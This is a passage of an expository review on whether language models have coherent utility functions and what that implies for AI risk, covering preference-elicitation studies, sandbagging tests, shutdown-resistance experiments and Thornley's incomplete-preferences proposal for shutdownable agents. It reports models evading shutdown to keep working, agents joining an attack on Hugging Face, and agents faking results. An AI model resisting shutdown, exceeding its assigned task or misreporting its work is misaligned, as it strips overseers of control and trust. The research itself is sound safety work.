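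A model can also be averse to ambiguity and still satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because those concern gambles with stated odds. Such a model need not be erratic. It could follow a definite rule that some economists use to describe people, which is to judge every bet by the worst probability they consider possible. Someone who thinks the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red would treat a bet on either colour as having a 30% chance of winning. Another representation theorem covers this rule, but it is not expected-utility maximization. An AI system that followed it would be cautious in unfamiliar situations, which many people would welcome.

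### Reading preferences from a network's scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat it as an open question whether a model satisfies the axioms. They tested twelve models available in June 2026, all without reasoning, on choices between two investments. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

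Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. To choose between the labels A and B, it divides the difference between their scores by the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. The Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, then gives the probability of each label. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

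The formula that turns a language model's scores into choices has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which the scores are utilities and the temperature adds noise. Economists have to estimate utilities from what people choose, but anyone with a copy of an open model can read its scores directly. Calling the scores utilities doesn't by itself show that a model chooses consistently, since the same formula applies when it chooses between "the" and "a". Buchanan and Foster accept this and say that the axioms of expected utility don't follow from the way the networks are built.

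The models passed several of the tests almost perfectly. They chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk, their rankings rarely formed cycles, and their preferences shifted gradually as the numbers changed. They did worse when Buchanan and Foster changed something that shouldn't matter. Moving an investment to another position could change its score, and adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

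Two of the tests have misleading names, because their results don't settle whether a model satisfies the axioms of the same name. "Completeness" here means only that the model answers with one of the labels offered, which a person with incomplete preferences could also do. The test with the third investment concerns the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", not the independence axiom that the Allais choices violate.

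Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that the instability affects choices only when two options are nearly equal. This fits the ladder results well. It is also a reason for caution about elicited utilities, because Thurstone's formula calculates the distance between two outcomes from how reliably a model picks one over the other. Swapping the order of the options removes a position bias that is the same for every pair, but not the effect of the other options available.

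They also measured each model's risk aversion. They assumed that an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ is worth μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a larger β means greater risk aversion. Of the two investments above, a model should take the riskier one if its β is below about 1.7 and the safer one if it is above. Every model was risk-averse, some much more than others. Qwen3-4B had shown almost no risk aversion when Tak and colleagues offered it simple bets with reasoning on. The models, tasks and settings were all different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a utility function measured in one experiment may not predict choices in the other.

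Buchanan and Foster then trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices matched their targets closely. Developers can evidently give a network a chosen utility function over investments.

### Training models to satisfy the axioms

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes that developers might train models to be coherent in general. Representation theorems make this possible without human judgment about which answers are good. A program could invent choice problems, put them to the model, measure how far its answers are from fitting any utility function, and penalize the model for that distance.

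For shopping choices, Andrews suggests a measure based on Afriat's theorem. The shopper who bought bread and wine in the wrong weeks spent £9 each week, though the other week's basket would have cost her £6. To remove the contradiction, we would have to treat her budget as only £6, two-thirds of its actual size, so her penalty is one-third.

For beliefs, the penalty is the sure profit that a gambler could make from the model's stated probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. At those odds, a gambler could sell it a bet that pays 50p if it rains for 30p, and a bet that pays 50p if it doesn't for 25p. The gambler collects 55p and pays out 50p, making 5p whatever the weather. A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, as Savage's theory requires. Andrews reports that nobody appears to have run a test of this kind on language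 models. The existing evidence therefore does not show whether any of them has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function that together explain its choices.

Some models already do well on the shopping test. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 when dividing budgets between two goods, better than people did. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by present standards, so either coherence doesn't take much intelligence or the test was easy. Andrews notes that the experiment used only two goods and few budgets, and expects more violations in harder versions.

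He acknowledges that developers would need more than his penalties to make a model behave well, because a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. He also thinks Savage's theory may be too narrow a standard, because it rules out a dislike of unknown odds. He recommends giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. A model trained this way might have a different utility function for every role.

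If developers adopted the proposal, passing a later coherence test would be even weaker evidence that intelligence alone produces coherence. The training would also conflict with the aim of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want an assistant to have no preferences between tasks. Anyone who thinks utility maximizers are dangerous has some reason to hope developers leave these penalties out.

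## Whether the measured preferences govern what systems do

A consistent ranking of outcomes isn't dangerous unless it affects what an AI system does. Omohundro's chess robot is a problem because it resists being unplugged. A robot that only stated a preference for winning when asked would not pose that problem. A language model's elicited utilities only summarize its answers, so researchers still have to find out whether they predict what it does in other tasks.

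### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They used the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Some outcomes were political policies, and others involved saving a number of people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

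The models then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and English translations of Chinese passages. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Kimi K2.5, for example, might write the same essay once to save 60 Tanzanians and once to save one Russian.

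Three small language models judged which of the two pieces was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered. They judged 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 in all. Leaving out ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), about what chance would give. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

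This result would mean little if the models always wrote equally well or the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad, so Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt in the same contest. When they ended the prompt with a plea for maximum effort, the piece won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer or translator, rather than a "skilled" one, produced the better piece 61.2% of the time. Pieces written for harmful prizes won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written for a contest with no sponsor.

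According to Ackerman's post about the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, the two researchers first tried strong pleas for effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where pleading made no difference. They then looked for writing tasks where it did. This is a sensible way to find tasks with room for improvement, but it means the 76.8% doesn't measure how much pleading improves a model's work in general. The pleas also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports.

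### What the null result leaves open

Preferred outcomes could still have a small effect on these models. Excluding ties left 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs to analyse. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 53.6% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.14, and a 76.8% win rate to a difference of 1.20. So if preferred outcomes do motivate these models, the effect is probably no more than about an eighth as large as the effect of pleading. The finding that 0 of the 28 combinations passed the statistical test adds little, because a typical combination had only about 138 decided pairs, and the preferred side would have had to win roughly 63% of them to pass.

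The null result is hard to reconcile with a utility maximizer that cares about the prizes and believes in them. Suppose that trying hard raises an essay's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and that the prize is better than nothing by an amount d. Trying hard then adds 0.2d to expected utility. If effort has no disutility, a maximizer should do its best whenever d is positive, whether the prize is one life or a thousand. That would produce the null result, but these models wrote better when someone pleaded with them, so they were not already doing their best. If effort does have disutility, a bigger prize should bring out more effort.

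A maximizer should write badly on purpose when d is negative, meaning that it would rather prevent the outcome. Elicited utilities don't show when that is, because their zero is arbitrary. Saving one cockroach ranks low, but it may still be better than saving none. A model is more likely to want to prevent some of the policies, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, which most of the seven models ranked last or nearly last. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gap in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, but there was no steady trend across the other pairs. Ackerman attributes the 57.3% result to models writing worse for policies they ranked low, not better for policies they ranked high. A maximizer would do this, but so would a model trained not to help with anything offensive.

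One reader of Ackerman's post suggested that the models might not have believed the sponsor's offer. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes had changed the writing in the same kind of prompt. But training might make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, whether or not it believes that anyone will build them. Ackerman's stronger reply was that when the models reasoned in writing before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. The preferred prize still made no difference on the essay task, the only one that Zhou and Ackerman repeated with reasoning.

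Another reader asked how people would behave in the same experiment. Nobody has tested this, and people might also write no better for a prize they know is imaginary. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the essay's topic, and a model following that instruction might ignore the sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that elicited preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly put more work into causes it favours. But their models could only write. They had no money to fund the preferred outcome and could bring it about only by winning a contest. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the strongest models, because of the cost.

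### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had already studied a wider range of behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they measured the preferences of five unnamed leading models among 72 possible recipients of donations, both by asking about pairs and by asking for a complete ranking of 36 of the recipients. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

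In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. The advice closely matched the models' preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is expected because "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?", but it shows that the preferences hold when the question is reworded and can appear in advice to a user who never asked about them.

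Models often declined to recommend a recipient, and all five declined more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low. Three of the models also gave different reasons depending on the recipients. When they refused in cases involving their favourite recipients, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision. With their least favourite recipients, they gave that reason only 51–61% of the time and appealed to neutrality much more often. A user who saw one such refusal could not tell that the model's preferences had made it more likely.

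How well the models worked depended on their preferences much less, if at all. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. One of the two that did better got 89.5% right for its favourites and 88.9% for its least favourites, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. On harder tasks that required tools, including computer-security challenges, none of the five showed a reliable difference, though there were too few trials to detect a small one.

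Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, motivated the study. Slama and colleagues note that they didn't measure it directly and that they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which left little room for strategy. They offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may override the preferences, in which case they could reappear where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be associations the models picked up from text, which produce consistent rankings but have little influence on anything else.

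By looking inside a network, researchers may be able to tell whether it represents an evaluation of a task or only the task's subject. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes fitting a utility function to a model's choices among 10,000 tasks and then looking for a pattern in its internal numbers that predicts the utilities. If the model tends to choose mathematics, such a pattern might only record that a task is mathematical. Researchers can check this by changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. The pattern should change along with the model's choices if it records an evaluation, but stop predicting them if it records only the subject.

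The results of the two studies are fairly consistent. Measured preferences carry over to other choices between described options, but they have little or no effect on how well a model works. This is little reassurance when a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants or distribute grants, because that work consists of choosing between described options.

Even choices don't always follow the measured preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off decisions, of the kind economists use to measure generosity, with preferences inferred from the same models' moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games, so a forecast based only on the one-off decisions would have predicted more generous play.

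*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* objects that earlier studies which found a gap between what models report about themselves and what they do relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in people. It compares these traits with questions about an intention to do one particular thing, which predict human behaviour better. By the same reasoning, a model's utility for saving people from Tanzania may be too remote from essay-writing to predict how well it writes. This is a fair defence of the models' consistency, but it doesn't help the risk argument, which uses a general utility function to predict conduct in situations nobody has asked about.

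### Contracts for paid work

Expected utility describes a model's choices better when the model has a stated goal and its own decisions determine how much it earns. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models programming contracts in series of nine. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it didn't. Before attempting the work, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see the record of its earlier contracts and profits throughout. The researchers ran 512 of these series for each model, arranged so that the model could do half of the contracts on average.

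For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold, a stated chance of success above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the models' decisions. They also reveal a utility function for money. An agent whose chance of success is exactly at its threshold p should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so if its profit so far is w,

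p u(w + 1) + (1 − p) u(w − 1) = u(w).

This rearranges to

p [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

Suppose a model that has earned $1 is offered contracts that pay $1 if it succeeds and lose it $1 if it fails, and it accepts only when it estimates at least a 60% chance of success. The second dollar is then worth two-thirds (0.4/0.6) as much to it as the first. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse in this sense.

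The second equation guarantees another result they report, that all the utility functions rise with profit, as a rational agent's should. If the first dollar is worth having, so is every other dollar, whatever the thresholds are, as long as they lie strictly between 0 and 100%. The real test was whether a threshold would fit the decisions, and it was fairly easy to pass because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the decisions, and the models stated their probability and their decision in the same line. A model that always said 90% and always accepted would fit any threshold below 90%, though a model whose decisions had nothing to do with its stated chances would have done badly.

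The risk aversion is also hard to interpret because all the models were overconfident. If a model estimates a 70% chance of success on jobs it completes half the time, and its decisions somehow account for this overconfidence, it can refuse every job it rates below 70% without being risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides its decisions. The prompt also included an instruction to decline any contract the models weren't confident about, which could produce the same caution.

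Most importantly for the risk argument, the prompt told the models to maximize profit. The experiment therefore shows that models can pursue an assigned goal fairly consistently, but not that they have goals of their own. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe a similar method for high-stakes decisions, which uses a model's stated probabilities and its choices to infer how it weighs different outcomes.

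Consistent decisions did not guarantee good results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero. Its decisions were roughly rational given its estimates of its chances of success, but those estimates were much too high.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

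Another way to find out whether AI systems pursue goals is to study their mistakes. A system pursuing the wrong goal should repeatedly err in the same direction. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, tested a version of this idea on language models.

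They split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Imagine asking three systems, four times each, how many days a delivery will take, when the right answer is 10:

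| System | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 12, 12, 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Third | 8, 10, 10, 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The first system's average answer is 12, so its bias is 2 and its squared bias is 4. Its answers differ from that average by −4, 0, 0 and 4, so the variance is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8. The third system is the most accurate of the three, and its answers vary less than the first's, but it has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise as a system improves if bias shrinks faster than variance.

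Hägele and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which now have much stronger successors. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, and for software, they recorded which tests the code passed.

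The longer the models reasoned or acted, the higher their error-incoherence, the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also divided each model's answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

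Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though the rise was noisy. Error fell in every group of questions, but on the hardest ones bias fell faster than variance, as it does between the first and third systems in the table. The same thing happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their ability to identify the right direction improved faster than their ability to reach the lowest point reliably.

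Averaging reduces this kind of inconsistency. Averaging four independent answers from the first system would reduce the variance from 8 to 2 and leave the squared bias at 4, so error-incoherence would fall from 67% to 33%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern with o4-mini. But averaging can't correct an action that has already been taken and can't be undone, such as permanently deleting the wrong file.

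They expect failures of capable AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that only a tiny fraction of all systems whose state changes over time optimize one fixed objective. This is weak evidence about trained systems, because programs that translate Chinese are also a tiny fraction of all programs, and training produces them without much trouble.

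The paper also reports a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published on his blog in 2023. One group ranked AI models, non-human beings, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. The survey includes animals and corporations, which can't take a multiple-choice test thirty times, but it measures people's impressions. People may think a worm is coherent because they know little about worms, and think a big company is incoherent because it does many different things or because they have read about its disputes.

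### Varying between runs and violating the axioms

Error-incoherence is different from incoherence under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a system can have either without the other. For example, a model with circular preferences can make the same choices every time, and a model whose preferences satisfy the axioms might still select the wrong option one time in ten. The experiments on choices between outcomes don't show how steadily models work, and Hägele and colleagues didn't test whether any model's preferences satisfy the axioms.

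Bias can also come from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. A model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia is making a consistent error, but probably because it is misinformed. A system can also pursue one goal by different means. A chess program that varies its openings and always wins would look erratic to someone who compared only its moves. This matters most for the open-ended safety questions, where Hägele and colleagues measured how much the content of the answers varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected, but different responses can serve the same preference. The researchers acknowledge that bias is not well defined in this setting.

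Hägele and colleagues also describe when their forecast would fail. Bias can come from a gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, or from a gap between what the training rewards and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap, along with the variance, but it won't shrink the second. If developers reward a coding model for passing tests when they really want software that works, a more capable model may get better at passing bad tests. Nearly all of its remaining error would then be bias, so its error-incoherence would be close to zero. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious gap of this second kind, so their results can't show how errors would divide in systems whose developers rewarded the wrong thing.

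## What follows for AI risk if systems are far from coherent

Experiments on language models have found preferences that are mostly orderly but often reverse between similar options. They have also found that these preferences have little effect on how well the models work. A risk argument that assumes a perfect expected-utility maximizer doesn't apply to such a system. Its conclusion could still be true, because some of the things people fear from a maximizer require much less than maximization.

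### How much coherence each conclusion needs

Writers on AI risk usually draw some or all of these conclusions from the utility maximizer:

| Conclusion | What the system needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues one goal without limit | One lasting ranking of nearly all outcomes, on which more is always better | Cycles, unranked outcomes, or a goal it can finish |
| It defends its goals against change | A lasting preference for keeping its goals over letting people change them | No preference between the two |
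| It gathers resources | Aims that use the same resource, each better than nothing | Aims that need very little, or need different things |
| It does harm within one long task | One goal for the length of the task, and a way to recover from mistakes | Mistakes it doesn't repair |

An agent that turns everything within reach into paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned machine, needs the most coherence. It has to rank nearly every possible future by the number of paperclips in it, and keep that ranking for years. If its preferences form a cycle or leave many futures unranked, there is no single quantity for it to maximize. Coherence isn't enough to produce this behavior, since Bales's example of a system whose goal is to win one chess game satisfies the axioms and then stops.

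A system can have incoherent preferences about many things and still defend its goals, as long as it reliably prefers keeping them to letting an engineer rewrite them. But having goals doesn't guarantee that preference. The usual argument for shutdown resistance is that staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so almost any agent will try to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how it weighs its goals, which is not part of the usual argument. He adds that a catastrophe for humanity would set back many goals. A system that wants to sell garden furniture, for example, needs customers.

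Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem with theorems that count the sets of values an agent could have. Thorstad describes one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which training settles how an agent behaves in familiar situations but leaves open what it values in new ones. Any set of values on which the agent would shut down in a new situation can be changed by swapping the value of being off with the value of some state the agent could keep returning to. With the swapped values, an agent that cares enough about the future will avoid shutdown. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the possible sets of values favour shutdown.

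This makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce every set of values that fits the familiar cases, which Thorstad finds implausible. For example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if she has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values doesn't tell us much about how it will behave with its actual values.

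### A circular agent that needs computing power

Gathering resources requires little coherence. Suppose an agent could design a drug, prove a theorem or forecast next month's weather. It prefers the drug to the theorem, the theorem to the forecast, and the forecast to the drug. Each project takes 100 hours on a large computer, and the agent has only 10 hours. It would rather finish any of the three than none, so it has reason to seek more computer time despite its circular preferences.

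Whichever project the system picks, it needs another 90 hours of computing time, so every plan it might follow starts with getting them, which it can do before choosing a project. No utility function represents its preferences among the projects, but the argument for getting computing power requires only that it prefer each project to doing none of them.

The cycle could even increase the agent's demand. If it does half of A, then half of C, then half of B, and then does A from scratch, it will use 250 hours to finish one project. AI Impacts compares incoherent agents to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the steering wheel from each other, and to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans. The agent may also have trouble keeping the hours it gets. If it will give up an hour of computing time for each swap around the cycle, a trader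 who knows this can take its hours away.

The cycle doesn't remove the reason to get computing power, but other facts might. If A needed a computer, B a field and C a piano, no single purchase would help with all three. An agent that never looks a step ahead won't prepare for anything. Even an agent that does prepare needs only 90 hours of computing, or 240 if it keeps changing its mind. That need would give it a reason to take every computer in the world only if its project were unlimited in size, and doesn't give it a reason to steal if it can get the hours by asking.

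### Five hundred steps

A harmful plan also has to be carried out. Suppose an agent follows its plan with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it completes 500 steps without deviating is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7%. It has an even chance of deviating within the first 69 steps. An agent like this can't sustain a long plan unless it notices its errors and repairs them, but repair makes a very large difference:

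| Share of errors it repairs | Unrepaired errors per step | Chance of 500 steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% |
| Half | 0.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% |

To repair an error, an agent needs something fixed to check its work against. This could be a preference of its own, a written plan, a set of software tests or the user's original request. A network with no lasting goals could therefore pursue a goal for days if that goal is written in a file it keeps rereading.

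The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose instead that four runs in five contain no errors at all, and in the fifth the agent errs at 5% of steps. The average is still 1% per step, but about 80% of runs are now perfect. Knowing an agent's average error rate is therefore not enough to rule out long plans. (Some errors are also harmless, like a typing mistake in a note.)

A 0.7% success rate also doesn't offer much protection if there are many attempts. If 1,000 copies of the agent try independently, we should expect six or seven to complete all 500 steps, and the chance that none does is about 0.1%. The agent might therefore be good enough for someone who needs only one successful break-in, even though it would be useless to a firm that wants a bookkeeper.

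METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined a days-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators could see that this conduct was harmful and directed at a goal without testing whether the agents' preferences satisfied any axiom of expected-utility theory. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

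Even resistance to shutdown can come from an assigned task. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to keep working 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

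Thorstad reasonably regards this as weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in order to cause a catastrophe, because the models may just have been trying to finish their maths. But that also means the result doesn't depend on coherence, since a model can obstruct its own shutdown to finish an exercise it won't remember in the next conversation.

### Incomplete preferences as a safety measure

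Some failures of coherence might make a system safer. Elliott Thornley, who objected that no theorem forces capable agents to have complete preferences, proposed in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that developers train agents to have incomplete ones. He developed the proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025).

He starts from the claim that complete preferences make it hard to build an agent that doesn't care when it shuts down. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. If we add one paperclip to the long run, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown, and if we remove one, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown. An engineer would have to keep the value of the two runs exactly equal in every situation.

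Adding £100 to the lawyer's salary doesn't give the woman who can't rank law against a career as a clarinettist a preference for law, as it would if she were indifferent. An extra £10 million might. Thornley wants an agent that lacks some preferences no matter how much either option is improved. His agent has preferences between two courses of events only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It may prefer more paperclips to fewer when comparing two one-step runs or two two-step runs, but it has no preference between any one-step run and any two-step run.

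Thornley gives an example in which the agent can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown is better in both, by 1 to 0 and by 3 to 2, so the agent allows it. Resisting makes the two-step column more likely, but the agent has no preference between the columns and won't give up anything to move from one to the other. Thornley calls this neutrality. He compares the agent to a person who is certain she can't affect when she will die.

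Thornley argues that in the real world no action settles how long an agent will run. A competent agent assigns some probability to every length whichever action it takes, so it can always compare its options column by column, as in the table. This is a reply to the worry that an agent with no preference will choose at random, and so will sometimes resist shutdown.

Thornley's proof covers cases where resisting shutdown loses the agent something and gains it nothing at any given run length. Suppose the agent could escape shutdown by moving to a bigger computer, where it would make 5 paperclips in a two-step run. Resisting would then produce more paperclips in two-step runs than not resisting, and the proof would no longer apply, unless the agent could also use the bigger computer while leaving its off switch working. Thornley's proposal targets only the agent's incentive to survive, so the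 agent would still have reason to acquire steel and computing power, which let it make more paperclips in a run of any length.

### Testing the proposal

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, trained programs to behave this way. The programs moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers reduced the reward when a program kept choosing the same length of run, and prevented it from remembering its earlier choices, so that it could do well only by choosing at random. On attempt i, a coin of value c earned

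λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where a is how often the program has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and a program has chosen the long run on both of its first two attempts. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one.

The researchers measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that a program collected, given the length it chose. They measured neutrality by how evenly the program spread its choices over the lengths, with a score of 1 meaning an even split between two lengths. On new grids, the programs scored about 0.75 on both measures. Their usefulness was 11% or 18% higher than that of programs with ordinary rewards, depending on the training algorithm. The 200 test grids were rotations and reflections of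 only 25 designs. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

A post about *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a harder test, in which language models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is encouraging because the test differed from the training. But a neutral agent would never accept such a loss, and 0.30 is still far from zero. The models were also choosing between described options, which doesn't always predict what a model does in other tasks.

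### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, giving the agent time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets both coins, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, however valuable the second coin is. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

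Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax dodger is making a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. Thornley's agent has no such preference between short and long runs, so it isn't failing by its own standards. But this doesn't help its owner, who may want the second coin. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximizes it will prefer longer runs. For many jobs, the owner could set and extend the agent's running time herself. Having no preference for longer runs would be a bigger drawback in an agent that has to look after itself, such as a probe far from anyone who could help it.

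Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the drawbacks. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares at all about people's wishes learns from an urgent request to stop that they want it to stop and that carrying on may be disastrous. Thornley doesn't deny that such training could work. He offers incomplete preferences as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent want what people want and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting them.

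Another worry is that the agent might fill in its missing preferences. Robert, the hospital administrator, had to settle on one exchange rate between lives to avoid waste, and a capable agent might similarly settle on one between long and short runs. Thornley replies that the agent can instead avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a result of this kind for agents that are uncertain about what will happen.

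A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worried that an agent with incomplete preferences might settle on a plan in which the shutdown button stays pressed or stays unpressed, and then prevent its operators from changing it. The reply questioned whether this affects Thornley's proposal. Guarding a button normally takes effort, and a neutral agent won't spend effort to change how long it runs. If guarding the button took no effort, neutrality alone wouldn't rule it out.

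*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends incomplete preferences. It studies a game in which a person tells a machine her preferences and whether to shut down, and the machine can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown be independent of each other. It also favours utilities that allow one thing to outweigh any amount of another, which violates the continuity axiom.

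### A committee with vetoes

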